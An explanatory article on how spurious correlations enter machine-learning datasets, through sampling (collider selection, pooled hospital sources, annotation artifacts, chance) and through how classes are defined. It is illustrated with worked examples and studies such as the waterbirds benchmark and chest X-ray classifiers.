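# Sampling bias and class definitions as sources of spurious features in machine learning datasets

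## What a spurious feature is, and its two origins

A spurious feature is something in the input that correlates with the right answer but that the developer does not want the model to rely on. Grass in pictures of cows is the usual example. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) describes how an image classifier can seem to recognise cows well but fail when a cow is not on grass. Cows and grass may go together in a set of pictures because whoever collected the pictures sampled unevenly, or because cows really do spend most of their time on grass, where they graze. A larger, more representative collection would correct the uneven sampling but would not remove the association that comes from grazing.

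### Training, groups and the bird example

In supervised classification a developer collects examples, attaches a label to each, and trains a model to produce the label from the input. The standard way to train is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Suppose there are $N$ labelled examples $(x_i, y_i)$, a model $f_\theta$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and a loss function $\ell$ that grows as the model's answer departs from the label. ERM looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss on the training set:

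$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big)$$

The formula does not measure which features a model's answers depend on, so two models that give the same answers on the training set get the same score even if they use different features.

Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than guessing when the experimenters moved the shapes, because it had learned to use location. A rule based on shape would also have worked on the training pictures, and so would one that counted white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three rules would get the same high score on new pictures from the same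 source.

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a benchmark in which a model must classify birds as waterbirds or landbirds, and most waterbirds appear in front of water. The core features are those the developer intends the model to use to decide the class, such as the bird's shape, bill and feet. The context is everything in the image other than the labelled object, such as the pond or wood behind the bird.

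A spurious correlation is a correlation in the data between the label and a feature that is not a core feature for the task. That feature (here, the water) is the spurious feature. If a model learns a decision rule that relies on the water, that rule is a shortcut. A dataset may contain many spurious correlations that a particular model never uses as shortcuts. *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on text classifiers, accounts for this with one step that finds correlations in the data and another that tests which of them the model relies on.

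A group is all the examples that share one class and one value of the spurious feature, so two classes and two backgrounds make four groups. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 photographs, half of each class, with 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. A model that predicts "waterbird" for water backgrounds and "landbird" for land backgrounds gets 950 photographs right, but misclassifies all 25 waterbirds on land and all 25 landbirds on water. Its average accuracy is 95%, but its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where it does worst, is zero. Those 50 photographs are counterexamples to the usual pairing of class and background, and the only evidence in the dataset that bird and background are separate things. If such photographs had no chance of being included, the dataset would lack overlap, the condition that every group has some chance of inclusion.

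### Deriving the two origins

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) gives a formal account from which the two origins follow almost directly. It starts with a ground-truth distribution, $P_{\text{gt}}(x)$, which is the reference population, or all the cases the dataset ought to represent, in their real proportions. Developers cannot sample from this distribution directly, so they draw the dataset from a distorted version of it, $P(x)$. The paper assumes that the drawing adds no errors of its own, so every fault in data collection lies in the difference between $P$ and $P_{\text{gt}}$.

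Each case has features, which can be as low-level as a pixel or as high-level as the colour of a wing. A task maps a set of input features, $F_{\text{input}}$, to a set of target features, $F_{\text{target}}$, and the two sets share no members. Some of the input features solve the task in the intended way. These form the subset $F_{\text{relevant}}$, and they are the core features under another name. A function $c(f_i, f_j)$, with values between 0 and 1, gives the strength of the correlation between two features. A correlation is then spurious when

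$$c(f_i, f_j) > 0, \quad f_i \in F_{\text{input}} \setminus F_{\text{relevant}}, \quad f_j \in F_{\text{target}}$$

that is, when it links the target to an input feature outside the relevant set. The definition does not mention causes. It sets no threshold of strength, and it does not require that the correlation break down later. Everything hangs on what the developer put into $F_{\text{relevant}}$.

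Such a correlation can have either of two origins. A sampling-induced correlation is present in the dataset but absent or weaker in the reference population, $P_{\text{gt}}$. It comes from the distortion that turned $P_{\text{gt}}$ into $P$, and unrepresentative selection is one of several ways it can arise. Steinmann and colleagues imagine a dataset in which the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature and the landbird pictures do not, although no fact about birds connects waterbirds with signatures. A class-definition correlation already holds in $P_{\text{gt}}$, because of what the class is or how somebody has defined its label. For example, waterbirds appear on water more often than landbirds do, in the world as well as in the dataset.

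That last name is not standard, and no other name is either. Steinmann and colleagues call nearly the same thing a world-induced correlation, a slightly wider term that covers any unwanted correlation in the ground truth, whatever the reason for it. They also report "world bias" and "historical bias" from other authors, while "dataset bias" can mean a spurious correlation of either origin. "Confounder" is the most likely of these words to mislead. In causal analysis it means a common cause of two things, but some machine-learning papers use it for the spurious feature, which Steinmann and colleagues advise against.

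Both origins can contribute to the same correlation. Suppose that 80% of waterbirds in the reference population are on water and 80% of landbirds are on land, while both figures are 95% in the imaginary collection above. The background rule is 95% accurate on the collection and would be 80% accurate on the population. Better sampling can remove the extra 15 points. The rule's remaining advantage over guessing comes from the birds' habits, so an ideal random sample would reproduce it.

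Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, make the same division with two examples from outside image recognition. In the first, the phase of the moon correlates with air quality in a small sample, but the correlation disappears in a new sample. In the second, the range of the tides correlates with how bright the nights are. The moon drives both and neither causes the other, so a statistician would call the correlation spurious. But it is stable, and Bell and Wang point out that someone could use it to predict tides fairly well.

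### The same water can be a core feature

If the developer chooses which features are relevant, a change of task can turn a spurious feature into a core one. For an ecologist who wants to sort the same bird photographs by habitat, the water becomes a core feature and the bird becomes a spurious one, even though the pictures and the correlation have not changed. A duck suggests a pond, but it may be standing on a lawn. Steinmann and colleagues make the same point about their own example, and add that general knowledge of the world helps to separate relevant features from spurious ones but cannot replace a statement of the task.

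No statistic computed from the dataset alone can establish that a feature is spurious. A statistic can show that water and waterbirds occur together, but a person has to decide that a classifier should not use water to identify the birds.

### Rival definitions

Not everyone defines the term this way. The survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) says that spurious correlations often stem from selection biases in datasets. It also lists unequal group sizes, random sampling noise and models' tendency to learn simple patterns, but it does not separately list correlations that a faithful sample would contain. Geirhos and colleagues had earlier emphasized natural relationships, such as the one between grazing cows and grassland, which they said create many opportunities for shortcuts.

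Ye and colleagues formally define the spurious attribute as "non-predictive" of the label, and they expect one attribute to occur with more than one class. Steinmann and colleagues objected to an earlier version of this definition, arguing that a spurious correlation can have a coefficient of one and that its strength should not settle whether it is spurious. This seems right, because if every waterbird in a collection is on water and every landbird on land, the background predicts the label without exception but is still the wrong feature to use. "Non-predictive" is also an awkward word for a class-definition correlation, because there the feature predicts the class in the world as well as in the data. The word could be read as "not what makes the bird a waterbird", but that repeats the relevance definition.

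Other papers define the term much more broadly. *UNMASK* counts any pair of label $y$ and attribute $a$ as a spurious correlation if knowing the attribute changes the probability of the label in the training data, $P_{\text{tr}}(Y=y \mid A=a) \neq P_{\text{tr}}(Y=y)$. Taken literally, this definition makes even webbed feet a spurious feature of waterbirds. It is adequate for finding an initial set of candidates, which the paper later narrows by testing the model. Gardner and colleagues had argued in 2021 that in language understanding every simple correlation between a single input feature and a label is spurious, because the surrounding words can always reverse one word's contribution.

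Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, tested that claim on a toy language of restaurant verdicts such as "the pizza turned out to be delicious". Suppose that reviewers like pizza and dislike sushi, and that a number $\alpha$ between −1 and 1 sets the strength of this preference. Pizza with praise and sushi with complaint each have probability $(1+\alpha)/4$, and the other two pairings each have probability $(1-\alpha)/4$. A sentence about pizza is then positive with probability $(1+\alpha)/2$, or 80% when $\alpha = 0.6$. "Pizza" and "delicious" both correlate with praise, but replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in a sentence leaves the verdict unchanged, whereas replacing "delicious" with "greasy" reverses it. A verdict can also depend on a word that does not correlate with it. In Eisenstein's example, writers negate the adjective exactly half the time in both positive and negative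 reviews, so "delicious" has no correlation with the verdict, although the verdict in each sentence still depends on it. Correlation with the label is therefore a poor guide to whether the label depends on a word, and Eisenstein concludes that no meaningful definition of spuriousness is possible without knowledge of the domain.

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) gives a formal counterpart to the replacement test. Let $X(z)$ be the input as it would have been if some irrelevant attribute had the value $z$, with all else fixed. A predictor passes if $f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$ for every pair of values. The paper describes two mechanisms that can link such an attribute to the label without either causing the other. One is selection, as when a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews and only the excellent horror films get that many.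 The other is a common cause, which can also be present in the reference population. For example, Steinmann and colleagues suggest that a bird's appearance and abilities determine both where it lives and which class it belongs to. These mechanisms match the two origins only loosely, since a common cause may be distributed differently in the training data and in later use. Veitch and colleagues also treat whether a given dependence is spurious as a judgement that each analyst makes for the application at hand, rather than something the causal diagram settles.

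Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, also apply the word "spurious" to some features that the label does depend on in the true distribution. They consider this kind more common in language tasks. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports that the field still has no unified, formal definition of a shortcut feature.

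One more definition deserves its algebra, because the algebra shows where the two origins come apart. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) treats a feature as spurious if it adds information about the target in training and adds none in deployment. Let $h$ be a predictor that uses core and spurious features, and let $\bar{h}$ be the same predictor averaged over the spurious ones for each value of the core ones. In deployment the squared error splits in two:

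$$\mathbb{E}\big[(h-y)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(\bar{h}-y)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(h-\bar{h})^2\big]$$

The last term is the variation in the output that the spurious feature causes. It is never negative, so a predictor that relies on the feature always does worse in deployment than the same predictor with the reliance averaged out. The proof assumes that the feature adds no information once the core features are known. A photographer's signature meets that condition when the model is deployed on other people's photographs, but water behind a bird meets it only if the bird alone is enough to determine the class. When the bird is too small and blurred for that, the water is still informative in any population where waterbirds are usually found near water, and a model that ignores it will make more mistakes there on average. Removing a correlation that comes from the class definition may therefore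 reduce accuracy.

### What researchers go by in practice

Bell and Wang studied how machine-learning papers justify the word "spurious". They searched Semantic Scholar for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut", and kept the 713 papers that had at least one citation and a free PDF. From a random 200 of these, they kept 49 relevant papers and added 16 from the bibliographies. They both read and coded these 65 papers to develop a set of categories, then applied the categories to the remaining 513, of which 222 qualified, making a final sample of 287.

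Only 12 of the 287 papers (4%) used a causal criterion, although the textbook meaning of "spurious" in statistics is non-causal. The other reasons fell under four criteria, and a paper could use more than one. The most common was generalisability, which requires a model to use correlations that hold on unseen data (126 papers, 44%). Next were relevance to the task (104 papers, 36%) and harmfulness, which requires a model to avoid socially or ethically harmful correlations (80 papers, 28%). The last was human-likeness, which requires a model to use what a person would use (53 papers, 18%). The percentages depend on the two authors' reading of how papers motivate their work, so they are better evidence that the criteria vary than of each criterion's exact share.

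Each criterion requires human judgment. To illustrate relevance, Bell and Wang describe a photograph of an angler holding up a fish from ImageNet, a large image collection. The photograph is labelled "tench", and there is no label for "angler" or "person", so the man counts as irrelevant largely because of the choice of labels. To judge generalisability, one must specify which data the correlation should hold in, since no correlation holds in every conceivable population. Human-likeness assumes a settled account of human vision, which psychologists do not have, and it conflicts with the aim of projects that try to outperform human doctors. Judging harm depends on whether one wants a model to reflect the world as it is. Most nurses are women, but an image generator that draws every nurse as a woman may still deserve criticism.

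A sampling-induced correlation fails the generalisability test as soon as the model is applied to the reference population. A class-definition correlation can pass on that population for years, until someone photographs a duck on a lawn or uses the model where the birds live in different habitats. The relevance criterion classes both as spurious, but it requires the developer to specify the task.

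| | Sampling-induced correlation | Class-definition correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the correlation exist? | In the dataset; it is absent or weaker in the reference population | In the reference population, and so in any faithful sample of it |
| Would a perfect random sample remove it? | Yes, down to whatever level the population itself has, apart from chance variation in a small sample | No; the sample would reproduce it |
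| Who has to decide what counts as spurious? | The developer names the core features and the reference population; a comparison with that population can then expose the distortion | The developer or user, by saying what the label should mean and which features may decide it; no comparison with the population can settle this |

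## How sampling creates correlations that the world lacks

A correlation can enter a dataset through which examples its makers kept, where they got them, or how people photographed or wrote them. It can also arise by chance when there are too few examples. Steinmann and colleagues, in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, attribute nearly all of this to selection bias in a broad sense, meaning that examples do not enter the dataset completely at random. This account is accurate but too general to guide repairs to a dataset, because more data helps with some of these problems but not others. People also plant correlations on purpose, to attack a model, to watermark it or, like the makers of the waterbird benchmark, to study shortcuts, but the rest of this section covers only accidental ones.

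### Selection that depends on class and context together

Suppose the reference population consists of 4,000 photographs of cows and camels. Half of each species stands on grass and half on sand, so the background does not help predict the animal. A curator then picks mostly the photographs that look right, keeping typical pairings of animal and background with probability 0.8 and untypical ones with probability 0.1.

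| | In the population | Probability of keeping | Expected in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 1,000 | 0.8 | 800 |
| Cows on sand | 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 |
| Camels on grass | 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 |
| Camels on sand | 1,000 | 0.8 | 800 |

The share of cows on grass has risen from 50% to 89% (800 out of 900), and the share of camels on grass has fallen from 50% to 11%, although every label is still correct. A model that classifies every animal on grass as a cow and every animal on sand as a camel would be right half the time in the population and 89% of the time in the dataset.

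The animal and the background both influence whether a photograph gets into the dataset. A variable with two causes is called a collider, and causes that were independent can become correlated if you look only at cases where the collider has a certain value. Anyone who works with the dataset looks only at photographs the curator kept. If one of these shows a cow, the cow is probably on grass, because she threw out most of the cows on sand.

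The size of the effect follows from the four probabilities. Take the odds that an animal on grass is a cow and divide them by the odds that an animal on sand is a cow. This odds ratio (OR) is 1 when animal and background are independent. If $s$ is the probability of keeping a photograph, then

$$\text{OR}_{\text{dataset}} = \text{OR}_{\text{population}} \times \frac{s(\text{cow, grass}) \; s(\text{camel, sand})}{s(\text{cow, sand}) \; s(\text{camel, grass})}$$

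In the example, the ratio is $1 \times (0.8 \times 0.8)/(0.1 \times 0.1) = 64$. The formula also shows that uneven selection alone does not create a correlation. Suppose the curator likes cows twice as much as camels and grass twice as much as sand, so that she selects a photograph with probability 0.8 for cows on grass, 0.4 for cows on sand, 0.4 for camels on grass and 0.2 for camels on sand. The ratio is then 1, and two thirds of each species stand on grass. The correlation appears only if her preference for a background depends on the animal. Reweighting the photographs using the selection probabilities could undo the distortion, but those probabilities are rarely known.

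Ordinary training takes in whatever correlation the selection has made. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Dataset Bias Problem from a Statistical Perspective*, define dataset bias much as *UNMASK* defines a spurious correlation, by a difference between $p(u)$ and $p(u \mid b)$, where $u$ is the class attribute and $b$ a non-class attribute such as the background. In the example, $p(\text{cow})$ is 0.5 and $p(\text{cow} \mid \text{grass})$ is 0.89. They rewrite the average loss that training minimises as

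$$\mathbb{E}_{p(b)\,p(u \mid b)}\big[\text{loss}\big]$$

so the lopsided pairing determines how much each kind of example counts. In one of their experiments the background colour of a digit usually matched the digit. With 0.5% counterexamples, an ordinarily trained network reached a test accuracy of 80%, and with 5% it reached 97%. When they instead paired everyday objects with types of image noise, the same change took accuracy from 28% to 59%. A curator who lets in a few more cows on sand may therefore do a lot of good, though how much depends on how hard the core feature is to learn.

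### Dates and pronouns in language models

Nobody records selection probabilities for the text that language models learn from. In *Selection Bias Induced Spurious Correlations in Large Language Models*, McMilin (2022) looked for signs of the collider mechanism without them. People usually need some access to resources to become notable enough for a Wikipedia biography. That access has depended on gender, to an extent that has varied with time and place. Access is therefore a common effect of a person's gender and date of birth, and it helps determine who gets a biography.

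*Selection Collider Bias in Large Language Models* (McMilin, 2022) gives an example. A random person born in 1801 is about equally likely to be a man or a woman, but a random person born in 1801 who has a Wikipedia page is more likely to be a man. People can keep these two cases apart because they know about the world outside Wikipedia. A model trained only on the selected text has nothing to compare it with, so it can learn that gender depends on birth date in general.

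To test this, McMilin wrote sentences with no clue to gender, such as one stating that somebody was a teenager in 1953, and hid the pronoun for BERT and RoBERTa to fill in. These are language models from 2018 and 2019 that predict hidden words. McMilin used 60 sentences for each date between 1801 and 2001, and 60 for each of 20 countries from the bottom and top of the World Economic Forum's gender-gap ranking. The models' probability for a female pronoun rose with later dates and was higher for countries near the top of the ranking. This pattern did not clearly differ between the larger and smaller versions of the models. In the earlier paper, the correlation between date and female pronouns was above 0.75, about as strong as in models that McMilin had trained further on Wikipedia biographies to get a rough upper limit.

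These results fit the collider account but do not prove it. McMilin could not observe which texts had been left out of the training data, and other explanations are possible. For example, writing about earlier periods may use "he" more often for people in general. The closest thing to a control was a test with the names of Reddit forums. RoBERTa's training data included web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while BERT's did not, and the correlation between forum and gender was five to ten times weaker in BERT than in RoBERTa. But forum topics are not obviously gender-neutral in the world, and McMilin calls for more robust tests.

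Such a correlation also does more damage in some tasks than in others, as *Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks* (McMilin, 2022) shows with a simulation. The simulation adds two independent quantities, $W$ and $G$, and some noise, then keeps only the cases whose total passes a high threshold, about 5% of them. A case with a low $W$ can only get in with a high $G$, so the two become negatively correlated within the dataset. This hardly changed the relation between input and answer when the input contained a real cause of the answer, but when it contained none, the correlation between $W$ and $G$ carried over into that relation.

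The larger version of RoBERTa behaved similarly. McMilin put different dates in front of a sentence in which a doctor tells a man that "he" would be at risk without a vaccination. The pronoun refers to the man, so it has to be male, and changing the date moved the probability of a female pronoun by about 0.1 percentage points. In a second sentence, the doctor tells the man that the doctor will be on vacation. There the pronoun refers to the doctor, whose gender isn't given, and the date moved the probability by 14 points. A later version of the work tested more models, up to the GPT-4 Turbo Preview that was current in February 2024. Model size had relatively little effect on the correlations, while instruction tuning and training on human feedback had the greatest effect.

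### Pooling sources that differ in two ways

Developers often combine data from several places to get more variety. If the places differ both in how common the class is and in how they record data, any feature that reveals where an example came from will predict the class in the combined dataset. It can do so even if it doesn't predict the class within any one place.

The best-documented case comes from hospitals. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels marked pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. The rates differed partly because most of the Mount Sinai images were portable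 scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, whereas all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The labelling also differed, because the program that read Mount Sinai's reports counted an image as positive if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

Zech and colleagues measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive image higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on images from both Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals combined. Its AUC was 0.805 on new images from Mount Sinai alone, 0.733 on those from NIH alone, and 0.815 on the Indiana images. The network probably did better on the combined set than on either hospital's images alone because it could tell which hospital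 an image came from, which helps only when images from both are ranked together. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined set.

A second network, trained to tell the hospitals apart, correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal token that technicians put in the corner of the field of view to mark left and right, because its appearance varied between hospitals. But cropping out the token would not have solved the problem. When the researchers divided 100 NIH images into 49 regions each, any one of about 36 regions per image was enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. They suspect that subtle differences in how the hospitals take, process and compress images made this possible.

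The hospitals differ in other ways too, so the difference in pneumonia rates may not have caused the poor transfer. To test whether it did, Zech and colleagues built five training cohorts, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and changed only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. In the table, the AUC for the hospital alone is calculated from the cohort sizes, and the other AUCs are their measurements.

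| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC from the hospital alone | Network's AUC on new images from both hospitals | Network's AUC on Indiana images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network scored on new images from the same two hospitals. On the Indiana images, the network trained on the balanced cohort scored best. I would not rely on small differences within the last column, because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and the confidence intervals are wide. But the gap between the two network columns is statistically significant in all four unequal cohorts and absent in the balanced one.

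The problem also exists within a single hospital. A network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient scans from its emergency-department scans without error in 6,254 test images, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%). Zech and colleagues later found that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the emergency department's images were stored with inverted colours, which they noticed only when they went through the images by hand.

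Whether the correlation between the hospital's mark and the label counts as sampling-induced depends on the reference population. The mark does predict the label if the tool will serve only these two hospitals, with their patients in these proportions. But if the tool is meant for patients anywhere, the correlation comes from the choice of hospitals.

### Photographers, search engines and missing negatives

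Real image collections are also selective, because photographers prefer certain views and search engines return certain kinds of picture for a keyword. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, measured the effect with a game called "Name That Dataset". They took 1,000 images from each of 12 well-known collections and trained a simple classifier to identify which collection an image came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for random guessing. Most people in their laboratories scored above 75%.

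Some differences between collections are harmless, since one may focus on streets and another on landscapes. But when Torralba and Efros cut out only the cars from five collections, a classifier could still identify the source 61% of the time, against 20% for guessing. One collection mostly had cars from the side, and another had a lot of racing cars. These differences hurt car classifiers, whose average precision, a score for ranking pictures with cars above pictures without, fell from 53.4% on the collection they were trained on to 27.5% on the others. The classifiers used 2011 methods, but in response to the objection that better algorithms would cope, as human vision does, Torralba and Efros argue that no reasonable algorithm can recognise a family sedan from the side if its dataset defines a car as the rear of a racing car.

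"Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias" (Torralba and Efros, 2011) separates several causes of bias. Selection bias arises when a dataset draws mostly on particular kinds of image, such as street scenes or the results of a keyword search. Capture bias comes from how people take pictures. They usually put the object in the centre, and almost every mug in an image search had its handle on the right. Label bias arises when people use different words for the same thing, such as "grass" and "lawn".

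Photographing mugs with their handles on the right creates a spurious correlation only if the other classes look different. If jugs and teapots also have their handles on the right, the handle's direction cannot help a model pick out the mugs. The pictures without the object therefore matter a great deal, and Torralba and Efros call a fault in them negative-set bias. Their example is boats, which nearly always appear on water. Suppose a dataset has 100 pictures of boats on water and 900 pictures without boats, of which only 10 show water. Then 91% of the water pictures contain a boat. If 300 of the 900 had shown water, the figure would be 25%. Boats are usually on water in the world too, but the collector strengthened the correlation by including too few pictures of water without boats.

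To test for negative-set bias, Torralba and Efros trained detectors for cars and people on each of six collections, then added negatives from the other collections to the test. Performance fell by 15% to 22% for three of the collections. Detectors trained on ImageNet, which has very varied negatives, did not get worse.

Balancing the number of examples in each class does not prevent these correlations. In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) balanced the numbers of men and women in four image collections used to measure gender bias. A small network given only a list of the objects in each picture still predicted the person's gender label correctly 71% to 81% of the time. These figures do not show how much of that accuracy comes from photographers' choices and how much from differences in what men and women do.

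### Traces of the people who write examples

In some datasets, people write the examples instead of selecting them from existing data. In natural language inference, a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (the "neutral" label). To build the widely used SNLI dataset, researchers showed crowd workers a premise and asked for one hypothesis of each type, so the workers had to write each sentence to fit a given label.

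Workers who write many hypotheses to fit a given premise and label develop shortcuts. In an example from *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), the premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. For the contradiction, the worker wrote that she was not taking money for her sticks. For the neutral sentence, the worker added a motive, to help provide for her family. Such shortcuts make negation more common in contradictions and statements of purpose more common in neutral sentences. The researchers trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone and found that it could perform well, although the task is to judge the relation between the premise and the hypothesis.

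The word "not" affects a sentence's meaning, but the rule that negation signals contradiction is still a shortcut because it ignores the premise. If the premise said that the woman was giving her sticks away, the same negated sentence would follow from it. Outside the dataset, there is no reason to expect negated sentences to be contradictions in general.

The problem is common in natural language inference datasets. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets to Improve Cross-dataset Generalization* (2019) cites work by Poliak and colleagues in which a model given only the hypotheses did better than always choosing the most common label on six of ten datasets. The problem has also persisted. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), the words that most strongly led a hypothesis-only model to predict contradiction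 were "not", "nobody", "no" and "never".

Replacing crowd workers with language models does not help much. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also do well on datasets written by three language models. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences did much better on the other models' sentences than on SNLI, which suggests that the models' sentences share some patterns.

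### Coincidence in small samples

Even a perfectly fair procedure produces correlations by luck if the sample is small. Suppose you draw 10 photographs at random, and some irrelevant feature, such as a cloud in the top left corner, has a 50% chance of appearing in each. The chance that it lines up perfectly with the labels, in one direction or the other, is $2 \times (1/2)^{10}$, or 1 in 512. That seems safe enough, but a photograph has a great many features. With $k$ independent features and $n$ photographs, the chance that at least one lines up perfectly is

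$$1 - \left(1 - 2^{\,1-n}\right)^{k}$$

For 1,000 features and 10 photographs, this is 86%. For 20 photographs it is about 0.2%.

Large datasets can also contain chance correlations, because the risk depends on the number of independent examples. A thousand frames from ten videos may behave more like ten examples than a thousand. Chance correlations can also arise in a small group within a larger dataset. The cow and camel dataset has 1,800 photographs but only 100 cows on sand, and a coincidence among those 100 could affect what a model learns about them.

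### Whether more data help

Collecting more data by the same process removes only chance correlations. If the curator works through ten times as many photographs by the same rule, she ends up with 8,000 cows on grass and 1,000 on sand, and the share on grass is still 89%. The larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. McMilin makes the same point formally, using earlier results in causal inference. If selection still depends on the answer once the input is known, training on the selected data will not converge to the unbiased relation without further data or assumptions. In Name That Dataset, the classifier kept getting better at recognizing each collection's signature as Torralba and Efros gave it more images, with no sign of levelling off.

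Data from a new source, by contrast, can supply the missing counterexamples. They can also create a correlation that neither source had. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *When More is Less*, using four public collections of chest X-rays and nine labels. They trained a network on one hospital's images, then on images from two hospitals, and compared worst-group accuracy over four groups: patients with and without the disease at each hospital. The added images came from the second hospital in the test, so this was close to a best case for adding data. Worst-group accuracy still fell in 47 of 108 comparisons, or 43%. When they held the total number of training images constant, it fell in 51%.

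A fall does not by itself prove that the networks used the hospital as a shortcut, because adding a hospital with little disease could also make a network less likely to diagnose disease in any patient. But a hospital shortcut should raise accuracy for sick patients at the hospital with more disease and for healthy patients at the other, and lower it for everyone else. Compton and colleagues found this pattern in 37 of the 47 cases. Balancing the disease rates between hospitals often helped, but not always.

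The new source can also be a device from another manufacturer. In *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*, adding images from such a device reduced a COVID-19 classifier's internal performance by up to 8%, while adding images from a second institution left it unchanged.

How much harm a new source does also depends on the disease. In Compton and colleagues' study, rates of both pneumonia and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) varied a lot between hospitals. Adding data from another hospital nearly always improved worst-group accuracy for cardiomegaly, but often reduced it for pneumonia. They suggest this is because cardiomegaly is easier to see on an X-ray, so a network can rely less on features that identify the hospital.

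## How the definition of a class brings correlations with it

If every photograph of a bird had the same chance of entering a dataset, most of the waterbirds in it would still be on water. The selection probabilities in the odds-ratio formula would cancel out, leaving the dataset with the same odds ratio as the population. In the imaginary population where 80% of waterbirds are on water and 80% of landbirds are on land, that ratio is $(0.8 \times 0.8)/(0.2 \times 0.2) = 16$. A random sample with 500 waterbirds would have about 400 of them on water, give or take 9. A larger sample would give a more precise estimate of the correlation but would not weaken it. With 50,000 waterbirds, the share on water would almost certainly be within one percentage point of 80%.

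A random sample also includes counterexamples at their real rate, here about 100 waterbirds on land out of 500. For other classes, it would include almost none. The rate depends on why the class and the context occur together.

### Four ways a class can go with its context

Members of some classes live, or are used, in a particular kind of place. Waterbirds are often on water, for example, and koalas live among eucalyptus trees. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus and colleagues, 2023) lists eucalyptus as a spurious feature of the ImageNet class "koala". A koala away from eucalyptus, such as on a vet's table, still belongs to the class, and anyone can get a picture of one with some effort. Exceptions also occur naturally. *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2025) shows a cheetah in South Africa after a snowfall, which a model that relies on the background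 could easily mistake for a snow leopard.

Other objects are parts of something larger, or people identify them by their use. A space bar is part of a keyboard, so nearly every picture of one shows other keys. Gymnasts use balance beams, so pictures of beams tend to include gymnasts. Counterexamples are much scarcer for these objects than for koalas. For example, a collector who wanted half of the space bars to be detached from their keyboards would have to take keyboards apart.

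Sometimes a class is defined partly by its context, so removing the context changes the class. A patio is a paved area next to a house, and the same paving in the middle of a public square is not a patio. The house is therefore a core feature, even though it is in the background. Context can also help identify an object without being part of the class definition. Janouskova and colleagues also give the example of a dog that a viewer can identify only by the owners standing beside it. If the label is "the neighbours' dog", whether it applies depends on who owns the dog. The owners' presence in the picture is good evidence of ownership, perhaps the only evidence, but the dog would still be theirs if they were not in the picture.

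Finally, a label may in practice cover more than its name, because it is coarse or because the annotators saw the whole scene. An annotator who labels a dark speck on the open sea "boat" might have labelled the same speck in a field "tractor". The sea helped decide the label, even though "boat" does not mean "thing at sea". A single label for a whole picture has a similar effect. If a picture of a person skiing down a slope is labelled "ski", nothing in the data limits the label to the skis. Steinmann and colleagues point out that a model learning to separate waterbirds from landbirds gets only images and labels, with no explicit information about what defines either kind of bird. Labels can also cover less than their names. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) left keyboards, dining tables and sports balls out of one analysis because these objects often appeared in the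 pictures unlabelled.

Let $o$ be the object, $c$ its context and $Y$ the recorded label. For koalas and space bars, $Y = g(o)$, and $c$ predicts $Y$ only because certain objects and contexts occur together. A model that ignored context could therefore, in principle, label every clearly visible koala correctly. For patios, the developer intends the rule $g(o, c)$, so a model that ignored context could not label them all correctly. For the speck at sea, the developer intends $g(o)$ but the annotators applied a different rule, $h(o, c)$, so the model would be marked wrong whenever it disagreed with the annotators, even if it was right.

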